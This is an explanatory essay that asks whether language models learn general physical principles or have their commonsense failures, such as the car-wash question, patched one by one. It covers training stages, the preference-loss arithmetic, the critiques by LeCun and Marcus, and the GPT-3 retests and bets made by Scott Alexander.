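# Do language models learn physical principles, or are their failures fixed one by one?

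## The question and the terms it needs

Large language models are the programs behind chat assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude. They learn mainly from written text, and they answer many questions about the physical world correctly, but they also get some very easy ones wrong. In the best-known recent example, someone wants to wash their car at a car wash 50 metres away and asks whether to walk or drive. The right answer is to drive, because the car has to be there to be washed.

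In February 2026, a Mastodon user named Kévin asked Perplexity, ChatGPT, Claude and Mistral this question. All four recommended walking, as Heejin Jo recounts in *Prompt Architecture Determines Reasoning Quality* (2026).

Suppose that a later version of one of these assistants answers "drive". Several changes could explain this. The model may now take account of the constraint, the physical fact that decides which action can work, which this question leaves unstated. It may instead have picked up a habit of answering "drive" whenever a question offers a choice between walking and driving. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Says Walk*, point out that both would produce the same answer. The training data may have contained the viral question and its solution, a problem called contamination. Or the model may have become better at using knowledge it already had. Getting a model to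 use such knowledge is called elicitation. Wu, Xue and colleagues (2026), in *Would You Walk to the Car Wash?*, found that models which had gone along with an impossible task could often supply the missing fact when the researchers removed the task and asked only about that fact.

Li and colleagues separate the first two possibilities by changing the errand. The person now goes to the same car wash to buy a gift card, so the car can stay at home and walking is the sensible choice. A model that tracks where the car has to be will switch its answer to "walk", while one that answers "drive" out of habit will still answer "drive".

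The wider debate is about the usual reason a model stops giving a foolish answer. One view is that developers find failures and train them away one at a time. Another is that models improve generally, and this removes the failures. A third is that models already have most of the physical knowledge but fail to apply it. Each view can be true of different repairs, and all three can partly explain a single repair.

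### How a language model is trained

The explanations differ on the stage of training at which the change happens. The first stage is pretraining. Everything after it is called post-training, which includes training on worked examples, preference training and reinforcement learning.

In **pretraining**, a model learns to predict the next piece of text in a very large collection. Each prediction leads to small adjustments in the network's parameters, the billions of numbers that determine its output. The model learns facts about objects at this stage because they help it predict text. For example, a story in which a glass rolls off a table usually goes on to mention the floor. The resulting base model continues text and does not reliably answer questions. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert (2025) gives the example of a base model that, when asked about the capital of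 France, continues with questions about the capitals of Germany and Italy.

**Worked-example training**, which the field calls instruction tuning or supervised fine-tuning, teaches this text-completer to answer prompts. Developers supply prompts with good answers, and the model learns to predict the answers by the same next-piece method. OpenAI used about 13,000 prompts at this stage for its InstructGPT models (*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, 2022). Tülu 3, an open recipe from 2024, used about a million examples, most of them written by other models. A worked answer to the car-wash question would make "drive" more likely after that prompt, but it is much less certain to help with a question about a bicycle and a repair shop.

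**Preference training** uses data in which a person, or sometimes another model, has marked the better of two answers to the same prompt. These marked pairs are called preference data. OpenAI's labellers ranked four to nine answers at a time, and a ranking of nine yields 36 pairs. The labellers agreed with one another on about 73% of comparisons, so the data are fairly noisy. Developers commonly use the pairs to train a reward model, a network that gives any answer a numerical score, and then train the language model to produce answers that score well. A newer method, direct preference optimization, trains the language model directly on the pairs, without a reward model.

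In **reinforcement learning**, the model writes its own answers, receives a score for each, and changes so that high-scoring answers become more likely. The score can come from a reward model or from an automatic check, such as whether the final number in a mathematics problem matches the known solution. Lambert notes that training with checked answers may go over the same problems hundreds or thousands of times, while training on worked examples makes one or two passes. If every attempt at a problem fails, or every attempt succeeds, the scores are all the same and the model learns nothing from them. Many developers therefore keep only problems that the starting model solves between 20% and 80% of the time. This kind of training works largely by teaching the model to solve reliably what it already solved occasionally, which is one reason it is hard to distinguish new knowledge from better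 use of old knowledge.

Real training recipes are more complicated than this sequence. In some 2026 recipes that Lambert describes, developers train nine or more specialist models and then use them all to teach a single final model. The makers of the leading assistants do not publish full details, so an outsider who sees an answer change from "walk" to "drive" between two versions usually cannot tell which stage caused the change.

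### What a preference pair can teach

Preference data is a natural way to correct a bad answer. A developer can pair the failed answer with a good one and train the model to prefer the good one. When developers collect such data because a model failed on a particular kind of question, the data is targeted feedback.

The standard training objective for a reward model is to make the following quantity, the loss, as small as possible:

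−log σ( r(x, better) − r(x, worse) )

Here *x* is the prompt and *r* is the score the reward model gives an answer. The function σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)) converts any number into a value between 0 and 1, and the logarithm is natural. Applying σ to the first answer's score minus the second's gives the reward model's estimate of the probability that a labeller would prefer the first answer.

Suppose that, for the car-wash question, the reward model starts with a score of 0.5 for "drive" and 1.5 for "walk", and the labeller marks "drive" as better. The difference is 0.5 − 1.5 = −1, and σ(−1) is about 0.27, so the reward model gave the labeller's choice a 27% chance. The loss is −log 0.27, or about 1.31. Training then raises the score of "drive" relative to "walk". When the scores are level, the probability is one half and the loss is 0.69. When "drive" reaches 2 and "walk" has fallen to 0, σ(2)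 is about 0.88 and the loss is 0.13. The slope of the loss with respect to the score difference has size 1 − σ, which has fallen from 0.73 to 0.12, so this pair now changes the reward model much less than it did at the start.

The scores enter the formula only through their difference, so adding 100 to both would change nothing. As *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) observes, the loss therefore determines which of two answers should score higher, but not whether either is good. It also has no term for why one answer should score higher. Suppose one reward model gives two points to any plan that brings the car to a job that needs the car, and another gives two points to any answer containing the word "drive". On the training pair, both give scores of 2 and 0 and have a loss of 0.13, so the formula doesn't favour either model. On the gift-card errand, the first model gives driving no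 advantage, while the second still gives two points to an answer containing "drive".

*Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback* (Hwang, Korkmaz and colleagues, 2026) describes the same problem in robotics. A robot arm is to pick up a box large enough for toys. Every comparison shows a large red box against a small blue one, and the labeller always picks the large red box. A reward model can fit these choices perfectly by colour alone, and may then favour a small red box over a large blue one. Each comparison carries at most one bit of information, which is too little to determine whether size or colour mattered. When the researchers attached a short reason to each comparison and trained the reward model to rely on it, accuracy under shifted conditions rose to as much as 1.5 times that of the baselines. The baseline loss was the one given above, but the tests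 used robot tasks, so the size of the gain is weak evidence about chat assistants. In language models, the misleading feature is often length. *Selective Tie Learning* (2026) lists verbosity among the features that preference training can reward because they predict the labels, whether or not they make an answer better.

Preference training can teach more than shortcuts. Suppose the training data included one more pair, with the gift-card errand as the prompt and "walk" as the better answer. The word-matching reward model scores "drive" two points above "walk", so its loss on this pair is about 2.13. The reward model that looks at whether the job needs the car gives neither answer any points, so its loss is 0.69. Neither model fits the new pair well yet, but the lower loss favours the second. A large and varied set of comparisons may contain many such pairs. The network also starts from what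 it learned in pretraining, and if it already tracks where the car is, the right explanation may be as easy to learn as the wrong one. Training can therefore lead to either explanation, and further questions are needed to find out which one the model learned.

### Patch and principle

A **patch** is a change that corrects the trained cases and close rewordings of them, but not other cases that the same principle governs. A **principle** is a rule about the physical world that gives right answers across new objects, wordings and numbers, and that the model does not apply where it does not hold. In the car-wash case the principle is that a thing must be at the place where someone is going to work on it. **Transfer** is improvement on questions that were not in the training. A patch and a principle predict different amounts of it:

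| Kind of question | Example | If the model has a patch | If the model has the principle |
|---|---|---|---|
| The trained question | I want to wash my car and the car wash is 50 metres off. Walk or drive? | Right: drive | Right: drive |
| A rewording | My car is filthy. There is a car wash just down the street. Do I go on foot or take the car? | Usually right, if the wording stays close | Right: take the car |
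| A new case of the same principle | My watch needs a battery and I left it at home. I am outside the repair shop. Go in now, or go home first? | No better than before the patch | Right: go home first |
| A similar case where the principle does not apply | I want to buy a gift card at the car wash, 50 metres off. Walk or drive? | Unreliable: "drive" if the patch responds to the words "car wash" | Right: walk |

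The first two rows hardly distinguish a principle from a patch. The third does, provided that the new case calls for a different kind of answer. A petrol station 50 metres away would be a weaker test than the watch, because a model with only a habit of answering "drive" would pass it. The fourth row detects that habit, but it is not enough alone, because a patch that responds only to a single sentence would leave the gift-card answer correct. Success on the third and fourth rows together is the evidence for a principle.

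Corrections to a model's factual knowledge can also be too narrow or too broad. In an interview for Stanford HAI's *How Do We Fix and Update Large Language Models?* (2023), the computer scientist Eric Mitchell gave the example of teaching a model that Rishi Sunak had become the British prime minister. If the adjustment is too slight, the model gives the new name only after one particular sequence of words. If it is too heavy, the model may give Sunak's name when someone asks who governs India. Mitchell added that a model could learn the new fact without its consequences, and so fail on a question about the prime minister's wife. Physical corrections carry the same risks, though they may have more existing knowledge to connect with, because physical facts are not arbitrary in the way that names of office-holders are.

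Patch and principle are two ends of a scale, and many real repairs probably fall between them. A model might learn that vehicles have to go to the places that service them, and so get the petrol station question right but the watch question wrong. Another might apply the full principle when the distance is a kilometre but fail to apply it when the distance is ten metres. Enough separate corrections, over different objects, might also produce behaviour that no test can distinguish from a principle. The useful question about a repair is therefore which cases it covers.

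### Three meanings of "physical principle"

People who argue about whether models "understand physics" often mean different things. Some mean everyday knowledge of objects, such as that a cup on a table moves when the table moves, or that a car has to be at the car wash to be washed. Wu and colleagues collected many questions of this sort, including some about plans to carry water in a slotted spoon and to fuel a battery-electric car at a petrol station. Seeing what is wrong with either plan takes no formula, but the questions are difficult because they don't mention the problem and they supply prices, times and distances to calculate with.

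Others mean textbook physics, where the principle is an explicit law and the task is to choose it and calculate. For example, a stone dropped from 20 metres takes roughly two seconds to fall if air resistance is negligible, because the distance equals ½gt² and g is about 9.8 metres per second squared. Models' training text contains many such problems with solutions. A model can be very good at them and still tell someone to walk to the car wash, because the errand, unlike the stone problem, isn't worded in a way that shows what kind of problem it is. Wu and colleagues contrast the everyday failures with the same models' skill at complex mathematics for this reason.

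The third meaning is a law that a network infers from data without being given the formula. For example, a network that sees the positions of planets over time might infer something equivalent to Newton's law of gravitation, in which the force is inversely proportional to the square of the distance. Accurate forecasts are weak evidence that it has done so, because planets move in regular orbits, and a network that has learned the shapes of those orbits can predict tomorrow's position without representing a force. It would go wrong only when something unfamiliar happened, such as the arrival of a second star. Recovering the law also wouldn't mean that the network knows anything about car washes. A result on one of the three meanings therefore needs a separate argument before it counts as evidence on another.

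## The case that failures are fixed one at a time

On this view, a language model has no general understanding of how objects behave. Training can correct its answer to one question, but there will always be others it gets wrong. The best-known supporters of the view are Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for work on neural networks, and the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, who often works with the computer scientist Ernest Davis. In *Gaslighting and reality in AI*, Marcus complains that LeCun dismissed his objections to language models in 2019 and later made the same points without citing him.

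### An object on a pushed table

In January 2022, Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, gave an example on the Lex Fridman Podcast. Someone puts an object on a table and pushes the table. Everyone knows that the object will move too, because it is sitting on the table. LeCun believed that no text explains this. He concluded that a model trained on text, even one as powerful as a "GPT 5000", would never learn it.

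LeCun argued that intelligence has to start from contact with the world, because text holds only a tiny part of what people know about it. Researchers had spent 30 years writing down everyday facts by hand in the hope that common sense would emerge, which he thought was basically hopeless. Babies and cats learn such facts mostly by watching. He also gave the example of a driver beside a cliff, who knows without trying it that turning the wheel the wrong way would be a disaster. A program that learned only by trial and error would have to drive off the cliff thousands of times to learn that this was a bad idea, and millions more times to learn to avoid it in every situation. If LeCun is right, correcting a chatbot's physical mistakes one by one would be similarly inefficient.

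Aschenbrenner (2024), a former OpenAI researcher, writes in *Situational Awareness* that GPT-4, released in 2023, could answer LeCun's table question "with ease". The essay includes no transcript of GPT-4's answer, so it doesn't show how many variations of the question GPT-4 could handle. A right answer still counts against LeCun's "never". GPT-4 may have learned it from discussions of the interview, in which LeCun had stated both the question and the answer. It may also have inferred it from ordinary writing about people jolting tables and spilling the drinks on them. A model can learn a fact that no text explains if enough texts depend on it, a possibility LeCun's argument overlooks.

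LeCun does not appear to have replied about the table in particular, but he has a general explanation for successes of this kind. In 2024 he told the Financial Times, in an interview that Slashdot excerpted, that models answer accurately only if they have had the right training data. In a conversation with the technologist James Manyika, published as LeCun and Manyika (2026) in *Learning Abstractions*, he said that developers train a model on the common questions, but the number of possible questions is infinite and there is "always a long tail" outside the training set. A system that had seemed very clever can fail there on a basic notion because it never trained on that version of the question. This would explain GPT-4's success if the table question had become one of the common ones. But LeCun could give the same explanation for any single right answer, so only questions that nobody has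 discussed before can test it.

LeCun has also tried to quantify how little data text provides compared with vision. In March 2024, in the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Yann Lecun*, he estimated that a large model trains on about 2 × 10¹³ bytes of text. A four-year-old has been awake for some 16,000 hours, or 58 million seconds. If the optic nerve carries 20 megabytes a second, the child has received about 10¹⁵ bytes, or 50 times as much. Fridman objected that language is already highly compressed, so a byte of text may be worth far more than a byte of vision. LeCun answered that language is only a rough representation of what people perceive and imagine.

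LeCun has since changed the figures. In *AI for the Real World*, a 2026 interview with Gamble, he assumed one byte a second for each of about a million nerve fibres per eye. That gives the child about 10¹⁴ bytes, roughly as much as the text used to train a modern model. With these figures, the child no longer has more data, so the argument has to rest on the kind of data. LeCun has some support for this, since someone who imagines a water bottle turned through 90 degrees doesn't seem to use words. But a count of bytes can't show whether written descriptions contain enough to work out what happens to an object on a moving table.

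### The tests of GPT-3

In August 2020 Marcus and Davis collected failures by GPT-3, then OpenAI's newest model. They wrote the openings of short stories and looked at how GPT-3 continued them. OpenAI had not given them access, so their colleague Douglas Summers-Stay ran the tests.

In one story, the host of a dinner party wants to serve dinner in the living room, but the dining table is wider than the doorway. GPT-3 had the host cut the door in half with a table saw and remove the top half. Marcus and Davis, in *GPT-3, Bloviator*, point out that people would normally tip the table on its side or take its legs off. If the door did have to go, they would take it off its hinges. A table saw is also built into a workbench, so it can't cut a standing door.

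In another story, someone at a party stirs lemonade with a cigarette because there is no spoon, and this turns out to be a bad idea. GPT-3's reason was that the cigarette kept falling on the floor, and then it switched to writing about a cremation association. In a third story, a thirsty character who can't smell anything adds a teaspoon of grape juice to cranberry juice and drinks it, and GPT-3 wrote that the character died. Marcus and Davis attributed this to GPT-3 having learned which words tend to follow which. Stories in which a thirsty person swallows a drink they can't smell often end badly, even when the drink is harmless.

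*Experiments testing GPT-3's ability at commonsense reasoning* (Marcus and Davis, 2020) gives the complete results, which are less one-sided than the article. Summers-Stay ran nearly every prompt twice, once with GPT-3 always choosing the most likely continuation and once with some randomness. GPT-3 failed the table prompt without randomness, but with it, the host sensibly took the table apart. It failed the lemonade prompt with randomness but succeeded without it, writing that the cigarette butt got stuck in the glass. The article printed only the failures. These support Marcus and Davis's charge that GPT-3 was unreliable, but they don't show that it couldn't find a sensible answer.

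A more serious objection is how Marcus and Davis chose the prompts. They designed the prompts to be hard, then tried them on AI Dungeon, a text game that ran on a version of GPT-3. They dropped any prompt that the game continued reasonably and kept no record of those prompts. They disclose this. Of the 157 runs, they graded 71 as successes, 70 as failures and 16 as flawed, but they call these totals "essentially meaningless" because the sample was neither representative nor systematic.

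A rough calculation shows how much the missing record matters. About 80 different prompts survived, and GPT-3 failed in 45% of the runs, which would be 36 of the 80 prompts. Suppose it would have handled all the dropped prompts correctly. The published results would then be consistent with a failure rate on the whole set of 36% if Marcus and Davis started with 100 prompts, or 4.5% if they started with 800.

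Some of the grades are also debatable. In one prompt, a diner with no spoon tries to drink soup using a pair of eyeglasses. GPT-3 had the diner ask a neighbour to share a spoon, and Marcus and Davis marked this as a failure because nobody does that in a restaurant. That seems harsh, since the story was already absurd.

All of this matters a great deal for any claim about how often failures happen and for any comparison between an old model and a new one. It matters much less for showing that failures exist, since one example, such as the sawn door, is enough.

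### What happened when they ran the tests again

In 2022 the blogger Scott Alexander tried six of the failed prompts on a newer GPT-3 and reported that it got most of them right. Marcus and Davis then reran the whole set, as they describe in *Experiments in Commonsense Reasoning in GPT-3* (Davis and Marcus, 2022). The newer version succeeded on 40 of 80 prompts (50%), compared with 45% of the runs in 2020. A difference that small on 80 prompts could easily be chance. However, they found the newer version's answers less bizarre and its mistakes subtler.

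The changes on individual prompts are more interesting than the totals. The grades here are Marcus and Davis's own:

| Situation | 2020, no randomness | 2020, some randomness | 2022, newer version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Table wider than the doorway | Failure: saw the door in half | Success: take the table apart | Success: turn the table sideways |
| Lemonade stirred with a cigarette | Success: the butt gets stuck | Failure: it falls on the floor | Success: ash gets into the drink |
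| Lemonade stirred with a napkin | Success: the napkin disintegrates | Failure: odd events follow | Failure: the napkin gets on a shirt |
| Coffee stirred with a pen | Success: the pen melts | Flawed: the pen gets coffee on it | Failure: the coffee spills |
| Flour soaked by rain | Failure: dry it out | Failure: dry it out | Success: buy more |
| Flour covered in detergent | Failure: dig through it | Failure: dig through it | Failure: dig through it |

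The flour prompts fit the idea of a narrow repair quite well. By 2022, GPT-3 answered that the baker would go out for new flour after a rainstorm, but it still answered that the baker would dig through dishwashing detergent to reach the old flour. Its answers about the napkin and the pen got worse. Davis and Marcus point out that Alexander could not have seen this decline, because retesting only the failures can reveal improvement but never deterioration.

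Retesting only failures also weakens the evidence that anything was repaired. The older GPT-3 had already succeeded once with the table and once with the cigarette. When answers vary from run to run, retrying only the bad runs will show some improvement even if the model hasn't changed. The right answers in 2022 are therefore poor evidence that OpenAI had fixed those two cases, or that GPT-3 had learned anything new about furniture. There is also no evidence that OpenAI trained on Marcus and Davis's prompts, although the economist Gary Smith suspected something similar after his own retest of GPT-3.

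### Corrected mistakes and a missing world model

In *Gaslighting and reality in AI*, more than three years after his first criticisms of GPT-2, Marcus granted that "lots of individual mistakes" had disappeared. But he thought language models still lacked a **world model**, an internal representation of how a situation works that can be used to predict what happens next. LeCun uses the term in much the same way, for a model that takes the state of the world and an action someone might take, and predicts the state that would follow.

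In *ChatGPT still isn't what it was cracked up to be* (2025), Marcus illustrates the difference with a story about his daughter. When she was three, she found a new way to get down from a café chair, by sliding backwards through the gap between the seat and the back. He believes she had never seen anyone do it, and he says she must have had some implicit theory of her own body and of how one object passes through an opening in another. A person with such a theory could also get a table through a doorway. GPT-3's 2022 answer about turning the table sideways might have come from a theory like that, or from the many written accounts of moving furniture.

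Marcus's view leads to a prediction. He offered to bet that he and Davis would find many failures of physical reasoning within a day of getting unrestricted access to GPT-4, according to a passage from Alexander's blog reproduced on the wiki page *gpt 4*. They kept looking for failures, and the list of tests in Davis's *Reports on Informal Experiments* runs to April 2025. It includes work on GPT-4, OpenAI's o1-preview and image generators that draw impossible bicycles.

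Aschenbrenner sees the same history as a series of defeats for Marcus, since GPT-3 overcame the obstacles Marcus named after GPT-2, and GPT-4 overcame those he named after GPT-3. Both accounts can be true, because a model can pass every old test and still fail some new ones. It would be more informative to know whether new failures are getting harder to find. We would know this if Marcus and Davis had counted how many prompts they tried before each failure, for every model since 2020.

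### The argument in steps

Neither LeCun nor Marcus sets the argument out formally, but it seems to have four premises:

1. Everyday physical situations are unlimited in number.
2. Developers can give feedback on only finitely many of them.
3. Without a general model of how things work, feedback on some situations does not help with others.
4. Language models have no such general model, and training on text will not give them one.

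It follows that developers can correct as many failures as they like and there will still be others to find.

The number of physical principles a model has to learn matters more than the number of situations it could face, and may be much smaller. The situations do seem unlimited, since a thousand household objects and a thousand jobs to misuse them for already make a million combinations, before anyone changes the wording or adds a complication. But there are also infinitely many sums, and a child who has practised a few hundred can do the rest. Networks can sometimes do this too. *Against LLM Reductionism* points to evidence that small transformers, networks of the same type as language models, can learn fully general algorithms for some kinds of addition from training on examples. Household accidents, unlike addition, don't follow one exact rule, but many of them share a cause. A cigarette,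 a biscuit and a paper napkin all spoil a drink because bits of them come off in it.

There is also little doubt that feedback is finite. OpenAI's 13,000 prompts for InstructGPT would cover about 1% of those million combinations, and even Tülu 3's million examples had to cover every other subject as well. LeCun adds that paying experts to write answers becomes "ridiculously expensive" as the range of questions grows. Feedback remains finite even though automatic checks and model-written examples make it cheaper.

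The argument's weak point is the claim that feedback does not transfer, and LeCun's own account of learning gives a reason to doubt it. In the 2022 interview he said that a young child needs only a couple of pictures to learn what an elephant is, because the child has already learned how to see. He described language networks in similar terms, and called the method of training them on a new task after pretraining "incredibly successful". If pretraining has taught a model to track where cars, cups and tables are in a story, a correction about a car wash might well help with a petrol station. If it hasn't, the correction will probably stay narrow. So the third premise does little to support the argument unless the fourth is true.

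LeCun supports that fourth premise mainly by arguing that text contains too little information. When Fridman asked him in 2024 whether a model could build a world model by predicting words, he replied "most probably no", which is more cautious than his "never" of 2022. Failures alone can't establish that the general model is missing, because a wrong answer may mean only that the language model failed to use what it had learned, as the results of Wu and colleagues suggest. Successes are inconclusive too, since a network can forecast a planet's orbit accurately without having learned the law of gravity.

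The conclusion that new failures would keep appearing has held up better than the argument for it. In February 2026, more than five years after Marcus and Davis tested GPT-3, four leading assistants recommended walking to the car wash to get a car washed. An ordinary user found this new failure with an easy question. But the conclusion is rather weak, because a model that had learned many physical principles imperfectly would also keep producing new failures, though they might be so rare that most users never saw one.

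### LeCun and Marcus up to 2026

In a November 2025 essay, Marcus restates his position with almost no concessions. He accepts that language models have become much better and more useful, but says that the core problems remain, with "always the same failure modes" across hundreds of models. He still expects a solution to need explicit world models and some built-in structure. The essay is more useful as a statement of his view than as evidence about physical reasoning, because its new example of a failure is a conversation about whether a seahorse emoji exists, and he wrote it before any of the 2026 models existed.

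In a lecture that Brown University (2026) reported in April, LeCun called the idea that language models will reach human-level intelligence "complete BS". His start-up, AMI Labs, had recently raised over $1 billion to build world models from video and other sensory data. He therefore stands to gain financially if language models fall short, as does Gamble, whose firm has invested in AMI Labs.

LeCun plans to train a network to predict only the predictable features of a scene. For example, when someone lets go of a pen balanced on a hand, it will certainly fall, but nobody can say in which direction. The network would learn a simplified description of the scene that includes the fall but leaves out the unpredictable details. It could then use this internal model to try out actions before choosing one. LeCun thinks this would let it handle situations it had never trained on, in which case nobody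 would need to correct it one situation at a time.

In the interview with Gamble, LeCun also accepted that language models are good at coding and mathematics, because manipulating symbols is a large part of the reasoning in those fields. In other fields, according to Gamble's summary of his view, they look smarter over time because they become more familiar with the kinds of questions people ask. He told her that they are "completely incapable" of predicting the consequences of actions. Taken literally, this is wrong, because GPT-3 correctly predicted the consequence of an action in 2022, when it continued the lemonade story with ash getting into the drink. LeCun presumably has a stricter test in mind, in which the system compares the results of several possible actions before it takes one. One right answer about a cigarette can't show whether a model does that.

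## The case that general ability removes the failures

In *My Bet*, Scott Alexander (2022) sees a record of progress in Marcus's lists of failures. He describes a cycle in which a company releases a model, and Marcus or someone else finds easy tasks that it fails and argues that these need real intelligence. A year or two later, a larger model of the same kind does them, and the critics move on to slightly harder tasks. Alexander concludes that language models may well lack something, but that the published failures don't show what it is, because the next model succeeds at the same tasks. He stresses that this doesn't prove Marcus wrong.

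If he is right, improving a model's general ability will also make it better at errands, so nobody has to train it on car washes specifically.

### Alexander's retests

In January 2020 Marcus published a set of prompts that GPT-2, the predecessor of GPT-3, had answered incorrectly. Alexander gave nine of them to the newest version of GPT-3 and counted between five and seven right answers, depending on how strictly he graded. For example, GPT-2 had answered that two trophies plus one more made five, and that a person from Mykonos would speak fluent Creole. The newer model answered three and Greek.

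GPT-3 did less well on the prompts about objects. In one, the speaker leaves some keys in a pub and goes home, and GPT-3 wrote that the keys were in the speaker's purse. In another, a bottle breaks and all the water comes out, and GPT-3 wrote that a third of a litre was still inside. Alexander marked both wrong. He was undecided about a third, in which GPT-3 wrote that a foot with an anvil dropped on it "will tend to bleed". He partly blamed the wording of the keys prompt, since people who write "my keys are now" usually mean that the keys have moved. When he asked directly where the keys were, GPT-3 answered that they were on the table in the bar.

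He then tried six prompts that the first GPT-3 had failed, including the ones about the dining table and the lemonade, and scored the newer version at 4.5 out of 6. It earned full marks on the everyday physical prompts and lost points on the ones about a lawyer who goes to court in a swimsuit and a conversation about buying someone a toy top. On the same six prompts, Davis and Marcus recorded three successes, one flawed answer and two failures, so a single run is a rough measure. Their rerun of all 80 prompts better measures the size of the improvement.

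Alexander also checked whether OpenAI had added Marcus's examples to the training data by hand. He tried a conceptually similar prompt for each one and reported that OpenAI hadn't. A model that had only stored answers to the exact wordings would probably have failed the similar prompts, so his check is good evidence against the narrowest kind of patch, but it can't rule out training on a batch of variations. He printed few of the similar prompts, so a reader can't tell whether they were rewordings or new cases of the same principle. He also didn't report giving them to the older models, which might have got some of them right too.

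The 2023 blog post *GPT-4 solves Gary Marcus-induced flubs* reported that GPT-4 had answered all 15 of Alexander's prompts correctly. One commenter suspected that OpenAI had trained on the prompts, but another had reworded a couple and got equally good answers. A third pointed out that the web pages about these prompts mostly quote the bad continuations, so a model that copied them would learn the wrong answers. That is a fair point, but it doesn't apply to every prompt, because Marcus and Davis's article also explained what the host should have done with the table.

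### Size was not the only change

In the full title of his post, Alexander credits size with solving the flubs. GPT-3 was far larger than GPT-2, with roughly 100 billion parameters against one billion by his round figures. But the model he tested had probably also been trained with human feedback. In January 2022, OpenAI made its InstructGPT models the default for outside developers (AIwire, 2022). Alexander did not say which version he used, but Davis and Marcus, who ran their tests in the same month as Alexander, used text-davinci-002. According to OpenAI's documentation, quoted in *Update to Mysteries of mode collapse*, OpenAI had trained that version on answers written by people and on model answers that labellers had scored seven out of seven.

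This kind of training can remove a failure without teaching any physics. The first GPT-3, given a story about clothes left at the dry cleaner's and asked where they were, continued with "I have a lot of clothes," which could plausibly come next in the story but doesn't answer the question. The newer version said that they were at the dry cleaner's. It may have learned only to answer questions. OpenAI's labellers preferred the outputs of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion. They were judging responses to general requests, not physical reasoning, but the result shows how much feedback can improve a model without making it larger.

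So Alexander's retests can't show that increased model size removed the failures. They fit somewhat better with the broader claim that general improvements of several kinds remove failures nobody targeted. Later defenders of his view seem to accept this. *Gary Marcus now saying AI can't do things it can already do* describes reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, as language models "with a bunch of extra reinforcement learning".

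### The bet

In June 2022 Alexander bet a commenter called Vitor $100 that image generators would soon follow complicated instructions. They agreed on five prompts, such as an astronaut in space holding a fox that is wearing lipstick. Alexander would win if, by June 2025, the best generator could get at least three of them right in every detail, with ten attempts at each.

*Now I Really Won That AI Bet* recounts how Scott Alexander declared victory in his bet with Vitor after three months, but professional evaluators then counted only one of the five prompts as a success. They counted two in January 2024. In June 2025 ChatGPT's 4o model succeeded on all five, and the agreed judge confirmed that Alexander had won. The prompts test whether a model can attach each property to the right object, which is only a small part of physical reasoning. But Vitor had argued that the task needed an internal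 world model, so the bet tested the same disagreement.

But the prompts had been public for three years. In *Scott Alexander's Misleading Victory Lap*, Marcus accepted that Alexander had won but replied that developers can build training data for any known problem. Marcus asked the same 4o model for five characters on a stage, including a bear with three heads and a doctor carrying a bicycle with no wheels. It failed four times in a row. Alexander had also found a failure, on a crowded prompt about a fox, a raven and a newspaper. He attributed it to something like a limit on working memory, which he expected better planning to overcome.

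Marcus and Alexander disagree less about failures than their exchanges suggest. In *What does it mean when an AI fails?*, Marcus conceded that for any given example, a right answer had become more likely. Alexander turned down Marcus's offer to bet on GPT-4 because he, too, expected Marcus and Davis to find plenty of mistakes. They disagree about whether the mistakes will eventually become rare. In *Somewhat Contra Marcus On AI Scaling*, Alexander put the chance at 66% that by 2030 a language model based on deep learning would make few or no embarrassing errors in practical reasoning, and perhaps do better than a ten-year-old. The car-wash failures of February 2026 show that the leading assistants had not yet met that standard.

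### Why predicting text might teach a model about the world

Extrapolating from past successes is a weak argument unless there is a reason for the trend to continue. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI and then its chief scientist, gave one in a 2023 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (*Ilya Sutskever*). He argued that a model can predict the next token (a word or part of one) well only if it understands the reality behind the text, because a model that has to compress the statistics of text does best if it works out what in the world produced them.

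The training objective makes this more precise. For each piece of text, the loss is −log *q*, where *q* is the probability that the model gave to the piece that actually came next. Averaged over a large collection, this equals

H(*P*) + D(*P* ‖ *Q*)

Here *P* stands for the true probabilities of each continuation and *Q* for the model's. The first term is the unpredictability of the text itself, which no model can reduce. The second term measures how far *Q* is from *P* and is zero only when they match.

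Suppose someone in a story tips a tray until the vase on it starts to move, and the next word is "fell". A model that has learned only which words tend to follow "the vase" might give "fell" a probability of 5%, for a loss of 3.0. A model that also keeps track of the tray might give it 50%, for a loss of 0.69. If learning about trays and vases improves one prediction in a million this much, it lowers the average loss by about 0.0000023. A general representation of what supports what would also help with cups, ladders and bookshelves. If it helped equally in one prediction in a thousand, the gain would be a thousand times larger. Training should therefore favour a principle over a list of separate facts, provided that the network can learn the principle.

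An experiment on the board game Othello gives this some direct support. In 2022 Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a GPT-type network on records of games and found a representation of the board inside it. When they altered that representation, the network's predicted moves changed to match the altered board. So learning to predict a sequence can produce a model of the situation the sequence describes. But Othello is a favourable case, because the board has only 64 squares and the legality of every move depends on what is on them. The state of a kitchen is harder to specify, and most sentences about kitchens don't depend on where the objects in them are.

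Sutskever's argument depends on the word "well". A model that predicted every continuation perfectly would answer any question that people answer reliably. Real models only approach this, and many shortcuts also lower the loss. Marcus attributes the improvement to newer models having more data about how people use words, which helps them match patterns without comprehension. Loss would fall under either account, but the example above suggests where they would differ. If a physical fact rarely affects what people write, failing to learn it barely raises a model's loss. Most people who write about short distances recommend walking, and very few of them are writing about someone who needs the car at the other end.

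*A one-question Turing test for GPT-3* tried to exploit this gap by asking which food would be best for propping a book open, and why. People know a lot about the relevant properties of books and food, but they rarely write about them together. GPT-3 often chose a banana, which is quite a good answer because it is long, fairly heavy and has a clean skin. Its reasons were much worse, such as "It is very brown." A commenter tried an early InstructGPT model with a different prompt format, and it chose a can of food because the can would be stable and not move during reading. This is the kind of general improvement that Sutskever's argument predicts, although better use of existing knowledge would also explain it.

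Alexander goes further and doubts that a mind either has a world model or lacks one. He thinks a world model develops gradually, as the deepest layer of pattern-matching. He asked a five-year-old the same questions Marcus had used, and she scored 73%, compared with 63% for GPT-3. Nobody would conclude from her mistakes that she had no idea how the world works. The comparison involves one child and about 15 questions, but it weakens the argument that a system that makes silly errors must lack a world model. It gives no evidence that GPT-3 had one, and Alexander put the chance that his account was right at close to 50%.

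Sutskever's examples were mostly about people, whose thoughts and feelings a model might deduce from what they write. He also told Patel that if language models disappointed, the most likely reason would be that they were unreliable. *Highlights from Ilya Sutskever's November 2025 interview* interprets his later remarks as undermining the idea that scaling language models alone will lead to general intelligence. Doubt about scaling is compatible with his original argument, since a model might learn a lot about the world from text and still not apply that knowledge reliably.

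### Research calculations with unpublished answers
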